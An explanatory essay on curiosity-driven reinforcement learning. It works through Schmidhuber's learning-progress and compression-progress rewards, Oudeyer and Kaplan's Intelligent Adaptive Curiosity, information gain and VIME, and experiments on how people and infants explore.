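An agent rewarded for prediction error stays with noise because the error there never falls. In the 1991 paper on curious model-building, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding decreases in error instead. Learning progress is the improvement in the world model's predictions that results from learning. An agent that seeks progress has no reason to keep rolling a die or rereading a page, because neither improves its predictions. But the agent can observe only its errors, so it has to estimate its progress from them, and some natural ways of doing so bring the noisy-TV problem back.

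### The confidence module

Schmidhuber added a second predictor, the confidence module, which receives the same input as the world model and learns how wrong the model's prediction is likely to be. The module can estimate either the probability that the prediction is wrong or the expected size of the error, for the whole observation or for each sensor reading separately, which gives four variants. It can estimate the probability by counting, so if the model has been wrong on 3 of 12 visits to a situation, the estimate is 0.25. For the expected error, the module can be a neural network whose output moves slightly toward each new error and so settles near the average.

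If c is the module's estimate of the error in the current situation, the intrinsic reward is

r_int = c(before) − c(after)

where "before" and "after" refer to the module's update on the latest observation. A drop in the estimate from 0.30 to 0.28 earns 0.02, and a rise of the same size costs 0.02. The controller tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of these changes, plus any extrinsic reward. Each time step runs as follows:

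1. The controller chooses an action, which the program sometimes replaces with a random one.
2. The world model predicts the next observation, the agent acts, and the observation arrives.
3. The world model learns from the observation, and the confidence module learns from the model's error.
4. The program adds the change in the module's estimate to the extrinsic reward, and uses the sum to update the Q-value of the action just taken.
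5. The controller learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value in that state.

Because Q-learning spreads value backwards, the agent can learn to cross familiar ground to reach a place where its model is improving.

The paper also describes a version without a confidence module. A network called H receives the same input as the world model and learns to predict how much the model's output will change when the model learns from the next observation. The reward is the absolute value of H's prediction. At lever B from the earlier sections, where each pull halves the squared error, the model's prediction rises by 0.23, 0.17 and 0.12 on the first three pulls. At lever C, where a coin flip decides whether the lamp lights, the same model's prediction moves up or down from 0.5 by 0.15. H learns the average change, which is 0 at lever C because the ups and downs cancel. H has to learn slowly,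 or its output would follow the latest flip. If H instead learned the average size of the change, regardless of direction, the reward at lever C would stay at about 0.15.

### Up to ten times faster than random search

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiment for the 1991 paper. The curious agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, which reacted to it partly at random and partly by fixed rules. Neural networks implemented the world model, the confidence module, the controller and the Q-values. Schmidhuber compared this agent with one that explored at random. He scored both only on their models' predictions of the deterministic reactions, so failing to predict noise counted against neither. The curious agent's squared error fell up to ten times faster because it soon concentrated on states where its model could still improve.

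Schmidhuber refers readers to a technical report for details and does not give the number of runs, the typical speed-up or the share of reactions that were random. The possible speed-up depends heavily on that share. In the building from the first section, only 10 of the 100 rooms held anything to learn, so an agent that went straight to them would learn about ten times faster than one that wandered. If 50 rooms had held something to learn, it would learn only about twice as fast.

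The experiment also had no agent rewarded for raw prediction error, so it shows that seeking progress can beat random search, but not that it beats the 1990 version of curiosity.

### The levers again

The first three pulls of lever B reduce the squared error by 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Lever A still gives an extrinsic reward of 0.12. An agent given these figures pulls B twice and then stays with A. It never pulls lever C, where the model already makes the best possible prediction and progress averages 0. When the reward was prediction error, the same agent eventually pulled only C.

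The total reward from B's improvements is also limited to 0.64, the initial error, because an error cannot fall by more than its full size, whereas a reward for raw error has no such limit.

An agent rewarded for progress learns easy material first, as Schmidhuber intended. A lever D might also start with a squared error of 0.64, but lose only a tenth of its remaining error with each pull. If an agent rewarded for error starts with one pull of B, it then pulls D seven times, because D's error stays higher than B's. An agent rewarded for progress pulls B three times before D's first reward of 0.064 is larger than the next reward from B.

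These figures assume that the agent is rewarded for its true progress. In the 1991 system, it is rewarded for the change in the confidence module's error estimate, which lags behind the actual error. The table shows the rewards for lever B if the estimate moves halfway toward each new error.

| Pull of lever B | Squared error | True improvement | Reward if the module first expects 0.64 | Reward if the module first expects 0 |
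|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The total reward is the module's first estimate minus its last, so it approaches 0.64 in one case and 0 in the other. The 1991 algorithm starts the module with random values. If its first estimate of the error is too low, the agent loses reward when it discovers that its model is wrong, and may abandon a lever worth learning. A first estimate that is too high causes a milder problem. If the estimate for lever C starts at 0.64 and falls to the actual error of 0.25, the agent receives a total reward of 0.39 during the correction and nothing after it.

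### Progress on the same flip

A simpler design would omit the confidence module and compare the model's error on an observation before and after learning from it. This can reward the agent for making its model worse. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. It sees heads and moves its prediction to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, and the agent is rewarded for an apparent gain of 0.0475. But 0.5 was the best possible prediction, so the expected squared error on a new flip has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525.

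Later flips do not cancel the mistake, because tails produces a reward in the same way as heads. This model moves a tenth of the way toward each outcome, which leaves 0.9 of the distance and 0.81 of the squared error. The measured progress is therefore always 19% of the prediction error, so rewarding it amounts to rewarding prediction error. The reward averages 0.05 per flip and never runs out. A model that memorized each outcome would do even worse, because its error on the same flip would always fall to 0 and the whole error would count as progress.

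Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, make a similar objection to the 1991 system. They say it measures progress by comparing errors just before and just after a single experience, and argue that this comparison is sensitive to chance and works only if the model learns slowly. The confidence module partly answers this objection. Each reward at lever C still depends on chance, but the module's estimate rises as well as falls, so the rewards average 0 in the long run.

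That average depends on counting negative progress as well as positive. cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, an online reconstruction of the 1991 idea, replaces negative progress with 0. Its agent chose 5,000 times among a region with 4 fixed values to learn, a region with 128, and a region of pure noise. In ten runs with different random seeds, the region with 128 values drew 43% to 47% of the visits. But the noise drew 30% to 33%, more than the 22% to 25% for the region with 4 values, which the agent had soon mastered. The average error on noise rises and falls by chance, and this agent received a reward for each fall but no penalty for the rises.

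### Comparing similar situations

Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, ran into a different problem. Their first system compared the model's average error now with its average error a little earlier, whatever the robot had been doing at each time. In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, they explain that such a robot can bump unpredictably against a wall, then stop and look at it. The error drops because the robot has switched to something easier to predict, but the system counts the drop as learning. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a robot that alternately opens and closes its eyes in front of a television showing "snow".

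Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity is designed to avoid this by comparing errors only within similar situations. The robot stores each experience as a point whose coordinates are its sensor readings and motor settings. At first, all the points belong to one region. When a region has collected a set number of experiences, such as 250, the program splits it in two along one coordinate, at the place that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.

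Each region has its own predictor, which can be as simple as finding the most similar stored experience and predicting the same outcome. Each region also records its prediction errors. Its learning progress is how much its average error, taken over about 25 errors, has fallen over its last 15 or so visits. If the average falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the progress is 0.10. To choose an action, the robot lists candidate actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random instead.

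In front of the television, experiences with open eyes and with closed eyes now fall into separate regions. The error stays high with open eyes and low with closed eyes, so there is no progress in either region, and switching between them brings no reward. The method also avoids the same-flip trap, because every error in the list comes from a new experience.

Oudeyer and colleagues left out Q-learning to make their results easier to interpret, so the robot looks only one step ahead. Splitting on one coordinate at a time also suits a robot with a few sensors better than one that sees 10,000 pixels. For the latter, later researchers had to develop estimators based on deep networks.

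### A noisy toy and a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the system on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot chose its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, and tried to predict its distance from the toy. Low sounds made the toy move at random. High sounds made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to 0. Sounds in the middle range made the toy stand still, and the distance then depended on the wheel speeds in a way the robot could learn.

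For about 250 steps the robot made all three kinds of sound equally often. It then concentrated on high sounds, which were easy to learn, and later moved on to the middle range. It rarely made the low sounds that produced noise.

The researchers compared this robot with one that acted at random and one that sought the largest expected error, as in the 1990 version of curiosity. They scored each robot by its error on middle-range sounds. The random robot learned fastest at first, because a third of its sounds fell in that range while the progress-seeking robot was still focused on high ones. After about 3,000 actions, the progress-seeking robot switched to the middle range, where it then spent 85% of its time, and it soon overtook the random one. Over 100 repetitions, it reached its final level about 2.6 times faster than the random robot, and with a lower error. In the researchers' learning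 curves, it also beat the error-seeking robot, which wasted time on situations with nothing to learn.

The other experiment used AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and one it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and swing a leg. Its sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It started with no information about how its actions affected these readings.

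In one run, the robot began with random actions and then mostly looked around. Next it bit in all directions, and then swung its leg without looking at the toy. After a period of looking around one of the toys, it bit the toy it could bite, and finally hit the toy it could hit. The order roughly followed the number of motor settings each action involved, which was two for looking, three for biting and four for hitting.

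Each run with the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a simulation on them and ran the simulation 200 times. In 34% of the runs, the robot went through the full sequence of looking, then misdirected biting and hitting, then successful biting and hitting. It reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and a period of successful hitting in 78%, although no one had given it either goal.

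The researchers had made the setting easier than most real environments. Visual tags marked the toys, and everything came to rest before the robot acted again, so the robot never had to predict the delayed effects of its actions.

### Plateaus, forgetting and useless skills

Recent progress is a poor guide when improvement comes late. With the lamp that flashes on every second pull, a recurrent network may keep predicting 0.5 for a long time before it learns the pattern. If the error stays at 0.25 for 99 pulls and drops to 0 on the hundredth, an agent that goes by recent progress has no more reason to stay before then than it has at lever C.

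Even an agent that knew the improvement was coming might not wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.25 that is 99 steps away is worth less than 0.00001 now, so the agent would prefer almost any other progress. With γ = 0.99, the same reward is worth about 0.09.

The simulated robot faced a problem of this kind. Its first cut separated high sounds from the rest, which left the noise and the learnable middle range in one region. The error in that region rose at first, so the robot avoided it. But some of its actions were random, and these gradually supplied enough examples for the program to cut the region again. The middle range then had its own list, in which the error was falling. Random actions can therefore get an agent past a plateau, but only if a few scattered attempts are enough to start the improvement, because they would be unlikely to supply a hundred consecutive pulls.

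Forgetting causes a different problem. If a neural network loses one skill while it trains on another, its error on the first skill rises and its learning progress there becomes negative. The agent then avoids the activity it needs to practice. The last column of the lever table shows the 1991 system after the agent has mastered lever B and then completely forgotten it. The confidence module still predicts an error of 0, so the first pull gives a reward of −0.32, and the rewards from relearning the lever only make up for this loss.

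Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose rewarding any change in performance, whether up or down. The agent would then return to activities it has begun to forget, or whose rules have changed. They argue that this also fits human behavior better, citing an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task.

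An agent rewarded for increases in error as well as decreases can gain reward by forgetting and relearning. If its error in predicting a lever rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.3, the signed rewards add up to 0 but the absolute rewards add up to 0.6, and the agent could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Absolute values also turn chance fluctuations into reward, as clipping negative values to 0 does. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity reduces forgetting by giving each region its own predictor, so training in one region does not overwrite what the robot learned in another. Chartouny and colleagues note that the field has no standard formula for learning progress, and call for experiments that compare the existing formulas on the same task.

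None of these formulas measures whether a skill is useful. Suppose a robot is learning to walk in a room with 1,000 switches, each of which sets a lamp to its own arbitrary brightness. If every switch gives the same rewards as lever B and each attempt at walking reduces the error by 0.01, the robot maximizes its reward by memorizing the brightnesses first. It presses each switch five times, 5,000 presses in all, before walking becomes equally rewarding.

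The endless films from the previous section also still distract the agent. The first scene of a new film brings an improvement of 0.32 and the second only 0.16, so the agent changes the channel after every scene.

The choice of units can change what the agent pursues. Recording a distance in centimeters instead of meters multiplies the squared error, and any improvement in it, by 10,000. Schmidhuber's later measure, compression progress, avoids this by counting improvement in bits.

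Oudeyer and colleagues defend learning for its own sake by arguing that skills learned in play may help with challenges nobody can yet foresee. This is plausible for biting and hitting, which are general ways of handling objects, but less so for the switches, because what the robot learns about one doesn't apply to the next.

### Learning progress in people

Early experiments with adults found no sign that learning progress guides exploration. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which people chose freely among 64 games and reported how much they were improving. The improvement they reported did not predict which game they played next. People tended to move from easier games to harder ones and to prefer new games to familiar ones. But people may judge their own progress badly,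 so later studies calculated it from their performance.

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analyzed data from 382 adults who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, players saw a member of one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the first family, a single feature determined the answer. The second had the same kind of rule plus an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the answer was random. Players tried each family 15 times, then chose which family to play on each of 250 more turns. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

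Players who expected a test spent 37% of their free choices on the random family, compared with 25% if they had chosen evenly. Players without a goal spent 23% on it and preferred the easiest family, at 33%. Being told to learn therefore led people to choose the random family more often, even though it was the only one where they could learn nothing.

To find out what guided individual players, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's choices:

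value of an activity = w₁ × (share of correct guesses) + w₂ × (learning progress)

They calculated both quantities from the player's last 15 attempts at the activity. Progress was the absolute difference between the share of correct guesses in the first 10 of these attempts and the share in the last 9. The full formula fitted better than either term alone for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra weight.

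The researchers then compared two smaller groups: people drawn mainly to activities where they made many errors, and people drawn mainly to progress. Of the error-driven players, 35% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64% of the progress-driven players, who spent less of their time on the random one. This is what we would expect from the lever examples. But the researchers sorted people by the choices they had already made, so the progress-driven players may also have differed in other ways that helped them learn.

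The results are better evidence that people keep track of progress than that they generally seek it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in each. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, so they tended to avoid activities where their performance was changing. The measure is also noisy. Because it takes absolute values, someone guessing at random would show average progress of about 0.14, while someone who was always right would show 0.

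In their own experiment, Poli and colleagues asked 55 adults to guess where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. The three characters' patterns differed in how noisy they were and how often they changed, and players could switch between characters at any time. Players were more likely to stay with a character when learning progress was high, and both progress and novelty guided exploration overall. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 102 children who played a touchscreen version.

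The adult study fitted a computer model to the players and defined current progress as the drop in the model's error from one trial to the next. A drop between two trials can reflect luck, as it did with the single coin flip. People who stayed after a close guess may also have been enjoying their success rather than their learning.

Infants can't report their progress or choose games, but researchers can measure when they look away. Francesco Poli and colleagues did this with 8-month-olds in 2020. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in detail. On each trial, a shape appeared in the center of a screen and then in one of four corners. There were 16 sequences of up to 15 trials. The shape always went to the same corner in four sequences, went there 80% of the time in six, and 60% of the time in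 the other six. A sequence stopped when the infant looked away for more than a second.

Infants kept looking at a sequence while they could still learn from it and tended to look away when they could not. How much they could learn from a trial predicted this better than how surprising the trial was or how predictable the sequence was. But the researchers measured learning as information gain, which is how far each trial should shift a learner's probabilities for the four corners, rather than as a fall in prediction error. Information gain can occur without a fall in prediction error. For example, the coin flip that moved a model from 0.5 to 0.55 shifted its expectations but made its predictions worse.

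Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, had offered another explanation of infant attention. In their experiments, 7- and 8-month-olds were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising, which suggests a preference for intermediate complexity. The two accounts often agree, because infants can usually still learn something from a sequence of intermediate complexity. Their predictions differ once an infant has learned all there is to learn from a noisy sequence. The shape may still sometimes land in an unexpected corner, but if only learning matters, the infant should lose interest.

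De Boer and colleagues later gave intelligence tests to 60 of the children from this and a related study, when they were three and a half. Children whose looking as infants had followed information gain more closely tended to score higher. The researchers took the parents' education into account, but this kind of study cannot show that curiosity raised the scores.

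## Information gain and compression progress

The infant studies measured learning by how far each trial should shift a learner's beliefs. This quantity is called information gain, and a designer can reward a machine for it. Unlike a fall in squared error, information gain does not depend on the units of measurement. A broader measure, compression progress, rewards an agent whenever it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed, even if it does so by thinking about old observations.

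### How much a coin flip teaches

Suppose a learner assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses and revises these probabilities after an observation. Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(h) × log₂ [ new(h) / old(h) ]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h. If a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers and the learner finds it, the probability for that drawer rises from 1/4 to 1 and the others fall to 0. The gain is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The gain is never negative, and it is 0 bits when an observation leaves the probabilities unchanged.

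Now suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, and the learner considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The learner's probability for heads is 1/2, so the first flip carries 1 bit of surprise whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, high values of θ become more plausible, and the learner's probability density changes from 1 everywhere to 2θ. With an integral in place of the sum, the information gain is

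∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits

Tails gives the same gain. The other 0.72 bits of surprise are noise, because a learner who already knew θ would still be surprised by that much on average. The table shows how the two parts change with further flips, averaged over all possible biases and earlier results.

| Flip | Surprise (bits) | Noise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
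| 1 | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.874 | 0.721 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.728 | 0.721 | 0.007 |

An agent rewarded for surprise would therefore earn about 0.72 bits per flip forever, while an agent rewarded for information gain would soon earn almost nothing from the coin. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove that expected surprise splits into information gain and noise in this way whenever the learner updates its beliefs correctly.

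They also tested the difference with Mastermind, a game in which a player works out a secret color code from feedback on guesses. In the ordinary game, which has no randomness, agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as agents rewarded for approximations to information gain. In a noisy version, one color in each game made the feedback unreliable. The agents rewarded for surprise learned less about the code in this version than agents that guessed at random, while the information-gain agents still did well.

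A learner's beliefs can change without becoming more accurate. More flips correct the error caused by a misleading first flip, but an error caused by a mistaken assumption can last. If the learner wrongly believes that someone swaps the coin before every flip, each flip gives it 0.28 bits of information about a coin it thinks is used only once. The reward then never fades, and the noisy-TV problem returns.

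### The 1995 system

*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) describes a curious agent for worlds in which the same action can have different results. The agent's world model was a table that counted how often each next state had followed each action in each state. The agent used the relative frequencies as probability estimates. Its reward at each step was the amount by which these estimates changed, and it used Q-learning to maximize this reward.

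They tried three measures of change: the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the change in their entropy (the average surprise they imply), and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. Suppose an action has led to one state three times and to another once, and the next try leads to the second state. The estimated probabilities change from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.6 and 0.4, so the first measure gives a reward of 0.3. If the counts had been 300 and 100, the same outcome would have given a reward of less than 0.004.

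In his 2010 review, Schmidhuber describes the system as rewarding the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the 1995 paper's results tables cover only the other two measures, which worked best. The system also compared successive predictions of the next state rather than beliefs about hypotheses. The first coin flip moves the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3, a divergence of only 0.08 bits, while beliefs about the coin's bias shift by 0.28 bits.

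Another peculiarity is that the first try of any action earned nothing. An action that always had the same result never earned a reward, because the estimate was already perfect after that first try. An agent with the levers from the earlier sections would have earned nothing from A or B, whose results never vary, and would have been rewarded only for the random lever C, until its estimates settled.

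The test worlds suited this preference. In the smaller one, the agent could move along a row of ten states by choosing one particular action out of ten, while the other nine left it in place. In the last state, every action sent it to one of the ten states at random, so nearly everything there was to learn was there. Random search produced the more accurate model for at least the first 8,192 steps, because the curious agent took time to discover where it could learn. By 16,384 steps the curious agent was ahead, and after 262,144 its remaining error was about a third of random search's.

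The larger world had the same layout, with 100 states and 100 actions. To capture 99.7% of the world's total entropy, random search needed 1.6 billion steps and the curious agent needed 26 million, about 60 times fewer. Most of this advantage comes from the layout. An agent that always went straight to the last state would get there about 98 times as often as one that acted at random.

The agent had no task in these experiments. In earlier experiments by Jan Storck, curiosity helped an agent collect external reward in one world and slowed it down in another.

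### From tables to neural networks

A decade later, Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, gave the name Bayesian surprise to the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. They proposed that it explains what draws people's eyes, and in their eye-tracking work 72% of gaze shifts went toward places with more Bayesian surprise than average. The unit of Bayesian surprise is the "wow". According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, one wow corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

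*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls their example of a television showing static the snow-screen paradox. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the set is broken, and the first frame of static convinces the viewer that it is. The viewer's beliefs shift by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and later frames don't change them further. But if the screen has 10,000 pixels, each randomly black or white, every frame still carries 10,000 bits of surprise in the ordinary sense.

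A table of counts or a short list of hypotheses is no use to a robot with continuous sensor readings. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximated information gain with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. The standard deviation expresses how uncertain the network is about that weight. After each observation, the program calculates how learning from it would change these means and deviations, and rewards the agent for the divergence:

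r = r_ext + η D(new weights ‖ old weights)

Here η sets the strength of the curiosity. If a weight's mean moves by 0.1 while its standard deviation stays at 0.2, the divergence is 0.18 bits. If the standard deviation were 1, the same move would give only 0.007 bits, because the estimate of the weight was less certain.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. In one, a car earned a reward only when it escaped from a valley, and in another, a simulated cheetah earned one only after running forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and VIME did much better.

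Later work suggests that the quality of the uncertainty estimates matters. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports that exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks when a network that represented uncertainty more accurately replaced VIME's. The algorithm that trained the controller stayed the same.

VIME divides each divergence by a typical recent value. This keeps the reward at a usable size, but the average reward may not shrink as learning slows down. If every action earns about the same reward, the reward does not favor any of them. If the remaining differences in reward come from approximation errors, the agent will favor actions whose rewards those errors inflate.

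### Two programs that bet against each other

All these systems predict the next observation in full, including details that may not matter. Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber developed an agent that could choose what to predict. Its two modules, called the left brain and the right brain, wrote programs in a general-purpose programming language. A program could act on the world, carry out calculations and store the results. Either module could propose running a program as an experiment and bet on a yes-or-no question about the outcome.

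*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives an example of such a question: will storage cell 15 contain the number 5 when the program interrupts itself? If the modules predict different answers and both accept the bet, the agent runs the program and checks. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1.

Suppose the left module puts the chance of "yes" at 90% and the right module puts it at 20%. The left module estimates that a bet on "yes" is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the right module estimates that a bet on "no" is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both therefore accept the bet, although the real payoffs must add up to 0. The loser then learns from its mistake, for example by copying the winner, and the modules have no more reason to bet on that question.

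If both modules correctly predict that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, a bet on it has an expected value of 0 for each of them, and running the experiment takes time they could spend on a profitable one. If both already predict the answer to a question correctly, they have nothing to bet on. The modules therefore tend to choose questions on which they make confident but different predictions, so at least one of them can learn from the result.

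The weakness of this design is that it measures novelty for each module only against the other's predictions. If both make the same wrong prediction, neither is rewarded for testing it. Schmidhuber reported simulations in which the modules developed new behavior in several stages, and one in which their bets helped the agent collect external reward faster. He also recommended that any new version use a more powerful learning algorithm.

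### Rewarding the bits saved

Schmidhuber published the general theory between 2006 and 2010. The agent stores its whole history of observations, actions and rewards, and a compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever the compressor improves, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the history, and p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after it learns. C(p, h) is the number of bits the agent would need to reconstruct the history exactly, including the bits that specify the compressor p and those that correct its mistakes.

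Suppose the history records whether a lamp was on or off after each of 1,000 pulls of a lever. Storing this history without a rule takes 1,000 bits. If the compressor finds that the lamp alternates and can express this in 50 bits, the reward is the 950 bits saved. If the lamp broke the pattern ten times, the compressor would also have to record when each exception occurred. Each takes about 10 bits, since it could be any of the 1,000 pulls, so the reward would be about 850.

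The compressed size has to include the length of the compressor. Otherwise, as Schmidhuber notes, a program could "predict" the past perfectly just by containing a copy of it. A copy of the lamp's history is 1,000 bits long, so storing it in the program saves no space.

#### Why both compressors need the same history

If the agent tested the old compressor on the old history and the new one on the longer history, the result would depend on the latest observations as well as on what the compressor had learned. Suppose the first 1,000 observations take 600 bits, and the agent then spends 100 steps in the dark, which take almost no bits to encode. The average falls from 0.60 to 0.55 bits per observation, even though the compressor has not changed. Kaplan and Oudeyer's first system had a similar flaw, because it counted a switch to an easier situation as learning.

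Testing on the whole history also detects forgetting and avoids measuring progress on a single coin flip. Suppose a model again moves its prediction for a fair coin from 0.5 to 0.55 after seeing heads. If the history contains 51 heads and 50 tails, encoding it takes 101 bits with the old prediction and 101.6 with the new one, so the agent loses 0.6 bits instead of gaining a reward.

Over a lifetime, the agent's total reward equals the number of bits needed to encode its observations when they arrived, minus the number needed to encode them at the end. The first number includes the description of the initial compressor. The ideal material for such an agent, including material it makes itself, therefore looks complicated at first and later turns out to be simple.

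Houthooft and colleagues showed that for an ideal Bayesian learner whose code length includes the bits needed to describe its beliefs, this reward equals the divergence in the opposite direction from information gain, D(old ‖ new). After the first coin flip, the reward is 0.44 bits, while information gain is 0.28. The two are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly, and VIME worked about equally well with either.

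#### Counting running time

A short description may take too long to use. Schmidhuber therefore gives a second measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time:

C(p, h) = length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)

In this version, p is a complete program that reproduces the history. Halving its running time lowers its score as much as shortening it by one bit. Suppose one program is 1,000 bits long and takes 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), and another is 1,010 bits long and takes 2¹⁵ steps (about 33,000). Their scores are 1,030 and 1,025, so an agent that replaced the first with the second would receive a reward of 5 bits for finding a longer but much faster program.

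#### Delay and cost

An agent that tested two compressors on its whole history after every observation would have made about a trillion predictions by its millionth step. To avoid this, Schmidhuber proposes running the compressor separately from the controller, perhaps while the agent "sleeps". The compressor takes a copy of the history so far, measures its performance, tries to improve, measures again on the same copy and then sends the reward.

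By then the agent may be doing something unrelated. If it collected the crucial observations in the morning and the compressor found the pattern at night, simple Q-learning would credit whatever the agent was doing at night. Discounting also shrinks a reward that arrives late. Schmidhuber recommends avoiding discounting where possible and telling the controller when each evaluation begins. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretically optimal controller for such problems, but no computer can run it in finite time.

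According to the 2006 paper, no experiment had yet used a measure based on the full history, and according to the 2010 review, practical systems had still looked only at parts of it. The experiments from 1991 to 2002 therefore tested approximations to compression progress, so their successes do not show that the full method is practical.

### A dark room, white noise and the digits of π

Three kinds of data show how the measures differ. The table is for a learner that already knows that the room is dark, that the noise is random, and how often each digit of π occurs.

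| Data | Surprise | Statistical information gain | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise on 10,000 pixels | 10,000 bits per frame | 0 | 0 |
| Digits of π | 3.3 bits per digit | 0 | Large if the compressor finds the rule |

Schmidhuber uses the example of a dark room to argue against a theory by Karl Friston and colleagues, in which agents act to make their observations predictable. Such an agent would seem to have no reason to leave the room, since darkness is easy to predict. An agent rewarded for compression progress would leave, because it would soon have nothing more to learn there and would stop earning reward.

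The digits of π show how compression progress differs from statistical learning. A learner that only counts how often digits follow one another needs about 3.3 million bits to store the first million digits. A program that calculates them might take 3,000 bits, so finding it would save almost all of that space. Even if the program ran for a trillion steps, the logarithm of its running time would add only 40 bits. This example assumes that the digits of π have no statistical pattern, which was a conjecture when Schmidhuber wrote.

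But the contrast depends on which hypotheses the statistical learner considers. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a tiny probability, 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, that the digits come from the π program, and otherwise expects random digits. Each digit the program predicts correctly makes it ten times as likely relative to chance. After about 900 digits, the program becomes more probable than random digits, and the learner's beliefs have shifted by thousands of bits.

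A more basic difference is that an ideal Bayesian learner has already worked out everything its observations imply, so it can gain information only from new ones. A real machine can't do this. It may store the digits for a year before it finds the rule, and compression progress rewards it when it does. Schmidhuber accordingly says that an agent can have fun by finding a better description of old data or by creating new data.

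A controller can also learn where progress is likely in places it has not yet visited. In one of his examples, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, while every blue box contains white noise. No box stays interesting for long, but the controller can learn the simple rule of opening the next red box.

### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber extended the theory to explain why people enjoy art, music, science and jokes. He defines the beauty of something to a particular observer as its compressibility, and its interestingness as the rate at which that compressibility improves:

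B = −(number of bits the observer needs to encode it)

I = the rate of change of B over time

The minus sign comes from the 2010 review. The 2008 paper leaves it out, although its examples require it.

Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to encode a new tune on first hearing, 600 on the second, 450 on the third and 450 on the fourth. The tune becomes more beautiful until the third hearing. Its interestingness is the number of bits saved since the previous hearing, which is 400 on the second, 150 on the third and 0 on the fourth. On the fourth hearing, the listener may still find the tune beautiful but no longer interesting.

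Earlier theorists, such as Max Bense, looked for an ideal ratio of order to complexity in works of art. Schmidhuber's account has no such ratio, because the same work can be too simple for one person and too complicated for another. People bored with a song they have just heard ten times may also dislike one in a completely unfamiliar style because they can't find a pattern in it. Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music follows strict rules that most listeners don't notice, and Schmidhuber observes that people who have studied the rules tend to like it more.

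Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, but it shortens the description of countless observations of falling objects. Einstein's theory of general relativity shortened that description further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large reduction of this kind a discovery. He thinks artists look for new patterns in much the same way, but scientists state the pattern formally, while people who enjoy a painting may be unable to say what they have learned from it.

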